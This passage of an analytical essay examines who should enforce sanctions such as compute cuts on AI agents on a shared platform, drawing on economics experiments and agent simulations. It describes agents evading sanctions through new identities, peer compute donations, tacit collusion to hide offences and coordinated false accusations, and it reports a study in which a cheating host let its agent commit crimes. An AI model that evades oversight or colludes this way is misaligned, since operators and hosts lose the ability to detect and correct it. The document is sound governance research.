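The same case shows that suppliers can make evasion harder. Anthropic linked accounts by their shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and detected one company's campaign while it was still running. It now shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud firms. If suppliers act on one another's warnings, a banned operator can't simply move to another supplier, but a mistaken warning could cut an innocent operator off from all of them.

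Arbel and colleagues argue that compute sellers would have their own reasons to prefer registered customers, since contracts with them could be enforced, so an unregistered copy of an agent would struggle to buy the processing it needs. They accept that sellers would still need a legal duty to check, because some would rather not know whom they are serving. Even a universal check on new purchases would not affect an agent already running on its operator's own hardware.

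An agent that does its thinking on its own machines must still reserve slots through the warehouse host. The host's one remaining advantage is that it can refuse or limit those reservations, a loss that no outside supplier of compute could make good. This sanction withholds access to the platform rather than compute, and it works only while the agent's operator has no other warehouse to use.

### Help from other agents

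A punished agent may not need an outside supplier if its peers donate compute, as some agents did in the Energy Society. If the haulier's agent had 2,000 credits worth only 0.05 each to it, it could donate them all to cover the retailer's whole loss of 400 and lose only 100 itself. The host could forbid credit transfers, but the haulier's agent could still help by planning the retailer's deliveries itself.

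Suppose the two agents agree to help each other whenever the host cuts either one's compute, and the agreement ends if either refuses. Each week they have a 90% chance of still dealing with each other the following week, so they can expect nine more weeks together. If each has a 10% chance of a cut in any week, and receiving help is worth 300 more than giving it costs, the agreement has a future value of

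9 × 0.1 × 300 = 270.

That is more than the 100 an agent gives up by helping now, so the agreement is stable. If the chance of continuing falls to 50%, the agents can expect only one more week, so the future value drops to 30 and an agent does better by refusing. Protection is also harder to sustain if one agent breaks norms much more often than the other, because the well-behaved one gives more help than it receives.

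Keeping quiet about a partner's offences is easier still, because it takes no compute and may avoid retaliation. Agents may not need to discuss it, just as the two firms in *Institutional AI* divided a market without talking. According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion is easiest among a few participants that meet repeatedly and can observe one another. They cite experiments by Keppo and colleagues in which language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied. That supports mixing models on a platform, although the experiments did not involve agents hiding offences from a host.

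Allies could also accuse a rival together. A host might trust three matching reports more than one, but only if the reporters are independent. If the three agents have the same owner, or have agreed to share the rival's customers, their reports are almost no better as evidence than a single report. New identities make this worse, because under Ye and Steinhardt's reputation rule, an agent that has ruined its standing with false reports could return under a new name and have its reports given the same weight as any newcomer's.

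### Leniency and rotation

Competition authorities break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents, with smaller rewards for those that report later.

Whether leniency works depends on how much the agents value their alliance. Suppose two agents have hidden an offence together, and each faces a 30% chance of losing 400. Reporting first saves an agent an expected 120. An agent that values the alliance at 30 would report, while one that values it at 270 would stay silent unless it feared that its partner was about to confess. The host could persuade that agent to report by adding a reward of more than 150. Leniency also needs a sanction that agents can't easily escape. If an agent can avoid the sanction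 by taking a new identity that costs 80, immunity is worth only 24 to it, which is 30% of 80.

Agents might also take turns offending and confessing to collect the rewards. Banerjee's proposal for pricing agents, which Idowu and colleagues describe, tries to protect reporters from retaliation by guaranteeing the first defector's revenue if the others punish it. In theory the guarantee is never paid, because the prospect of it stops the collusion. But leniency may do nothing about agents that have begun colluding without representing it as collusion, since they would have nothing to confess.

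The host can instead shorten the relationships that protection depends on. Idowu and colleagues suggest regularly changing which agents deal with each other and which monitor them, much as regulators rotate their staff. In the example, cutting the expected time together from nine weeks to one would make mutual help unprofitable. This is still mostly a proposal for AI agents. New monitors would probably help only if they ran on a different model. Frequent reshuffling would separate honest agents that had learned to trust each other, so the haulier and the retailer might need a contract for slot swaps they used to settle with a message.

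## Who should hold the power to cut an agent off

Every remedy for evasion gives somebody more power. A host that links an operator's identities can cut off every agent the operator runs, and suppliers that share warnings can shut an operator out of most of the market. In the warehouse, that power could go to the agents themselves, the host, the company that supplies the compute, or a body that the three companies choose, such as an arbitrator.

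| Holder | What it sees | What it can cut | What it could gain by abuse | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | Their own dealings with the accused agent | Their own help and trade, unless the host gives them more power | A weaker competitor | The host |
| Host | The platform's log and messages | Compute and access on its own platform | An advantage for its own agents, or savings on compute | A court, or operators that threaten to leave |
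| Compute provider | Who the customer is and how much compute it uses; a model developer can also see requests | An operator's whole supply from that provider | An advantage for its own agents or models | A court, or a rival supplier willing to serve the operator |
| Chosen body | Whatever the companies and the host show it | Nothing directly, because it has to instruct the host | Favours from whoever appoints or pays it | The companies that appointed it, or a court |

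The host is best placed to observe most offences, but it may also gain from a false verdict. An arbitrator has less to gain from one but has only second-hand evidence.

### One enforcer or many

Giving one person the power to punish does not by itself make people cooperate more. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, had 240 students play a public goods game in groups of five for 30 rounds. Four members could contribute to the pot. The fifth, chosen at random, could not contribute but received the same share. In half the groups only this fifth member could punish, and in the other half only the four contributors could. The information players received about each contribution was correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

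At every level of accuracy, peers punished people who appeared to have contributed more than the punishers themselves had. The single punishers did not target above-average contributors at any level, but contributions were no higher with a single punisher. At 75% accuracy, contributions were lower in the second half of the game, though earnings did not differ significantly. With perfect information, most players contributed close to the maximum under either system, leaving little room for a difference. Each version also had only eight groups.

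Fischer and colleagues suggest that the single punishers were fairer because they did not contribute themselves, so nobody's generosity made them look bad and they had no feuds to pursue. This is another reason to choose a host that runs no agents of its own. Such a host still needs good evidence, because contributions fell under both systems as information got worse. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, also found that the success of central punishment depended on how well players could observe one another and on avoiding antisocial punishment.

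People respond better to an enforcer they have chosen. Grossman's *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (2011) describes an experiment with 1,543 Ugandan farmers, also published with Delia Baldassarri. Groups of about ten farmers played six rounds. Each round, farmers received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and could put coins into a shared pot, which the researchers doubled. In two-thirds of the groups, one farmer became the monitor after the second round and could pay one coin to take three from another member. Monitors received no share of the pot, so they gained nothing from punishing. Some groups picked the monitor by lottery and others by secret ballot.

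Farmers contributed 15.0% more with a monitor picked by lottery than with no monitor, and 25.4% more with an elected one. Much of the increase came before any monitor had punished anyone. After a penalty, farmers added almost a full coin to their next contribution if the monitor was elected, compared with 0.57 of a coin if the monitor was picked by lottery.

Elected monitors punished about as many people as the others, and there was only weak evidence that they set a higher standard. The elected monitors were wealthier, better educated and more often men, but these traits did not predict contributions. Grossman therefore attributes the difference to legitimacy, meaning that farmers felt more obliged to accept a monitor they had helped choose. The farmers may also have noticed qualities that the researchers did not measure, though they came from different villages and could not talk during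 the game.

Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players build up an enforcer gradually. The 350 students played 20 rounds in groups of five. Each student began with a punishment power of 1, so spending one unit removed only one unit from the target. In 27 groups, members could give some or all of their power to others before each round. In another 27 groups, the researchers imposed exactly the same shifts in power. In the remaining 16 groups, everyone's power stayed at 1.

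Contributions fell when power stayed equal, and they did not fall significantly less when the researchers imposed transfers of power. When members chose whom to empower, contributions rose slightly, and earnings grew faster than with imposed transfers. Members tended to give power to people who had contributed and punished free riders. Powerful members earned less than average because they spent more on punishing.

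Even so, cooperation declined in 10 of the 27 groups that made their own transfers. For most of the game, these groups transferred about as much power as the successful ones, but they less often gave the most power to the member who had punished free riders most reliably. The three companies could likewise review an arbitrator's past decisions before appointing one.

Letting people choose their own rules can also fail. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) formed groups only from people who had cooperated little in an earlier game. These groups contributed a lot under strict rules that the researchers imposed, but not when they had to vote on the rules themselves. Elections can also let a majority exploit everyone else. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon found that elected leaders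 generally secured full contributions, but that a bare majority sometimes took advantage of what the others contributed. The retailer and the haulier could do this to the furniture maker by appointing an arbitrator who favours them. Requiring all three to agree on the appointment would prevent this.

An arbitrator also has to be paid, and a permanent enforcement fund can be expensive. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) describes a game played in groups of five. Each player could put €0.50 into a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 3.1 and divided equally, or sit out and receive €0.40. Players could also pay €0.50 into a "police" fund before knowing what the others would do, and for each payment into the fund, every free rider lost €1. Or they could wait until they knew what the others had done, then pay €0.50 for each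 free rider they wanted to fine €1.

Eight groups could pay into a punishment fund or punish individually, and at first did little of either. After ten rounds, the researchers extended the fines to people who contributed to the pot but did not pay for punishment. Most players then paid into the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and almost nobody punished individually. The paper's title calls this a preference, but players who stopped paying would have faced fines from those who continued.

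If everyone contributed and nobody paid for punishment, each player would earn €1.05 a round. Paying into the fund reduced that to €0.55, even when there was nobody to punish. In groups that had only the fund, earnings fell by about a third once the fines for non-payers began. The warehouse companies could avoid much of this cost by paying an arbitrator for each disputed case and letting the host handle the rest.

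These results apply more directly to operators than to agents. The retailer's managers may accept a compute cut from an arbitrator they helped choose, and be less likely to look for another supplier. There is no comparable evidence that a language model complies more readily with a judge it helped elect.

### Enforcers that profit from punishing

The monitors in Uganda could only lose money by punishing. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested what happens when punishers profit instead. One player received $20 and could either keep it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first. People who knew the punisher would get a bonus for punishing shared less often than people who faced no punisher. An unpaid punisher made no difference to how often people shared in this one-round game.

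In a longer version of the experiment, paid punishers took money after 72% of selfish choices, compared with 51% for unpaid ones, but they also did so after 23% of fair choices, compared with 8%. Sharing dropped as soon as paid punishers were introduced, before players had experienced any unfair punishment, so suspicion alone was enough to reduce it.

A rule that allowed punishment only for keeping the whole $20 largely solved the problem. Players shared more often, and the bonus no longer mattered much. But few people seem to foresee the danger. Of 399 players who stood to receive a share and could choose a punisher, 42.5% chose a paid one, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Alam and Rai estimate that choosing paid punishers who could impose severe penalties cost players about 20% of what they would have earned with no punisher.

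*Punishment*, a review of research on why people punish, reports a similar result from Liberia. Punishment by leaders promoted cooperation there when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they benefited from punishing.

A compute host can profit from cutting agents off. If a four-day cut withholds 2,000 credits and the host resells them at 0.05 each, it earns 100 from every finding of guilt, whether or not the finding is correct. The host could remove this motive by charging a flat fee for enforcement and agreeing not to resell withheld credits.

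### A host that cheats for its own side

A host that also runs agents has a more direct reason to cheat. In their first three studies, Hyland-Wood and colleagues had one honest program apply the rules of the simulated town. In Study 4, they divided the ten agents among three organisations. A and B had three each, and C had four, including Anchor, which was instructed in its profile to create conflict. The rules prohibited the four crime tools, and agents could report any crime that was not blocked.

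In two versions of the town, C was the host. It ran the software that refused crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other two versions, each organisation kept its own copy of a signed record. An action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it. A report succeeded only if the organisations other than the accused agent's found the crime in the record.

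C was honest in one version of each kind. In the other, the researchers' code made C cheat by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting those crimes from its log, and having one of its agents falsely accuse an agent of A or B every four game hours. The table gives totals for each version over five runs of two game days each.

| | Crimes committed | Crime attempts refused | Agents' complaints upheld | Scripted false reports upheld |
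|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | – | – |
| Cheating host | 71 | 6 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | 88 | – | – |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | – | 0 of 55 |

An honest host worked as well as the shared record did. Under the cheating host, every false report led to a penalty for an innocent agent. Anchor, an agent of C, committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against other agents of C. Agents of C filed 15 of the 42 complaints, so the host was also failing agents on its own side.

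Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected agents of A and B to stop reporting crimes or to strike back, but the agents did neither. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. No agent proposed removing any agent of C. This may be partly because their prompts stated that the record would prove a reported crime even when the host was cheating. Operators should therefore check a host's conduct themselves rather than rely on their agents to notice.

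The difference between the cheating host and the shared record results largely from the study's design. The researchers scripted the cheating and wrote the rules that blocked it, using a protocol that two of them had designed. No agent could attack the protocol.

The study also left out a form of cheating that matters for compute cuts. Under the shared record, each organisation could refuse its rivals' actions, so a dishonest one could have blocked legitimate actions, but C treated the actions of A and B honestly in every run. The study did not test two organisations conspiring against the third either.

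In the warehouse, signed copies of the reservation log would make it much harder for the host to delete records of its own agent's hoarding or invent an offence by the haulier's agent. The host could still cut the haulier's tokens without a reason, because it runs the processors, but the haulier would have evidence to take to a court or an arbitrator. However, competitors with copies of the whole log would see one another's bookings.

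### Compute providers as enforcers

A compute provider outside the platform might have less reason to favour one of the agents. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers should help governments enforce AI regulation. They point out that airlines already check passengers' identities and refuse boarding for specified violations, and that banks must keep records and act against illicit payments. Compute providers could similarly protect AI models from theft, record who uses how much compute, verify what customers tell regulators, and restrict compute for customers who break the rules.

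The proposal is about companies that build and deploy the most advanced AI, with workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. Providers can oversee these companies partly because they can learn the relevant facts without reading the companies' data. A provider knows who is paying and how much compute they use, and can probably tell whether they are training a model or running one. This information does not reveal the retailer's hoarding, because a call that reserves an unneeded slot looks like any other call. Heim and colleagues also leave services that sell access to ready-made models out of their main proposal, although most agents get their compute that way.

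Even a model developer, which can read the agent's requests, would need the host's log. Providers are therefore better suited to confirming which customer runs an agent, and to cutting it off after someone else has judged the case. They could act alone when the violation is visible in the computing itself. Heim and colleagues' examples include an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

Several objections apply even if providers only carry out other people's decisions. Losing one supplier can be serious because the market is concentrated. Competition authorities in the US and UK have examined the ties between AI firms and large cloud companies. Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have little effect on competition because it covers so few customers. Policing the everyday conduct of agents would cover far more customers, so that reasoning would not apply.

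Providers may also compete with the customers they cut off. Model developers sell their own agents, and some leading AI firms own data centres or partner closely with cloud companies. Judging an agent's conduct can also compromise privacy, since it can mean reading its operator's messages and business plans. Heim and colleagues hope that further research will let customers prove specific facts about their computing without revealing the rest.

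Stopping an agent can harm people who had nothing to do with the offence. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes contracts under which withdrawing an agent's authority also cancels the credentials of every sub-agent that depends on it. This makes a dangerous agent easier to stop, but if a retailer's agent has handed its food deliveries to sub-agents, those deliveries stop too. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, includes a narrower measure that freezes one agent's task while the others continue.

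US law offers little guidance on who should make these decisions. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), no American rule written specifically for AI settles how an institution should stop a running AI system. The government directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was an export-control measure. An American operator that loses its compute would probably have to rely on its contract and general law.

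### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Many safeguards have to be in place before anything goes wrong. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues for setting limits in advance because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, which include establishing who can pause an agent, revoke its authority, dispute its actions or repair the damage. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a related proposal by Chan and colleagues for shared systems outside any one agent that would identify agents, report incidents and reverse harmful actions.

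*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that platforms should disclose how they treat agents and justify restrictions by actual or reasonably expected harm. Alam and Rai's experiment supports publishing limits on the enforcer, since people shared more once they knew that the enforcer could not punish fair players. There is less evidence that publishing the penalties deters agents. The published ladder of penalties in the *Institutional AI* market did little to prevent first offences.

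The firms in that market improved once they received notices, though the fines may have helped too. Notice also lets an operator correct a mistake, which an unexplained cutoff does not.

The evidence on whether to limit the size of a penalty is mixed. In Gross and colleagues' experiment, the more a player lost to punishment, the more they raised their next contribution, but in Fischer and colleagues', low contributors generally responded best when the penalty was not too large. Limits on duration are easier to justify, because they cap the harm from a wrong decision even if nobody hears an appeal.

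In the simulation by Pitt and colleagues, adding appeals to graduated sanctions raised the total the agents obtained by only about 3%. Appeals may matter more when the enforcer is dishonest, but only if someone other than the enforcer hears them. In Study 4, the cheating host rejected every complaint it judged.

Experiments with people, such as the one in Liberia, give the most support to separating the judge from the compute supplier as a safeguard. Study 4 shows the danger of letting one party host, judge and compete, but it did not test a separate judge.

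This evidence favours dividing the power to cut an agent off in the warehouse. The host could keep the log and impose the cuts, and an arbitrator acceptable to all three companies could decide disputed cases. Each company would hold a signed copy of the log entries about it. The compute provider would act only on the arbitrator's ruling, except in an emergency it could see for itself.

The host would sometimes need to act before the arbitrator could. The contract could let the host halve an agent's tokens for one day. The cut would then lapse unless the arbitrator confirmed it. The contract should also specify whether the retailer keeps the slots its agent had already reserved. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the agreement that withdraws an agent's authority also settles the legal status of the agent's earlier actions.
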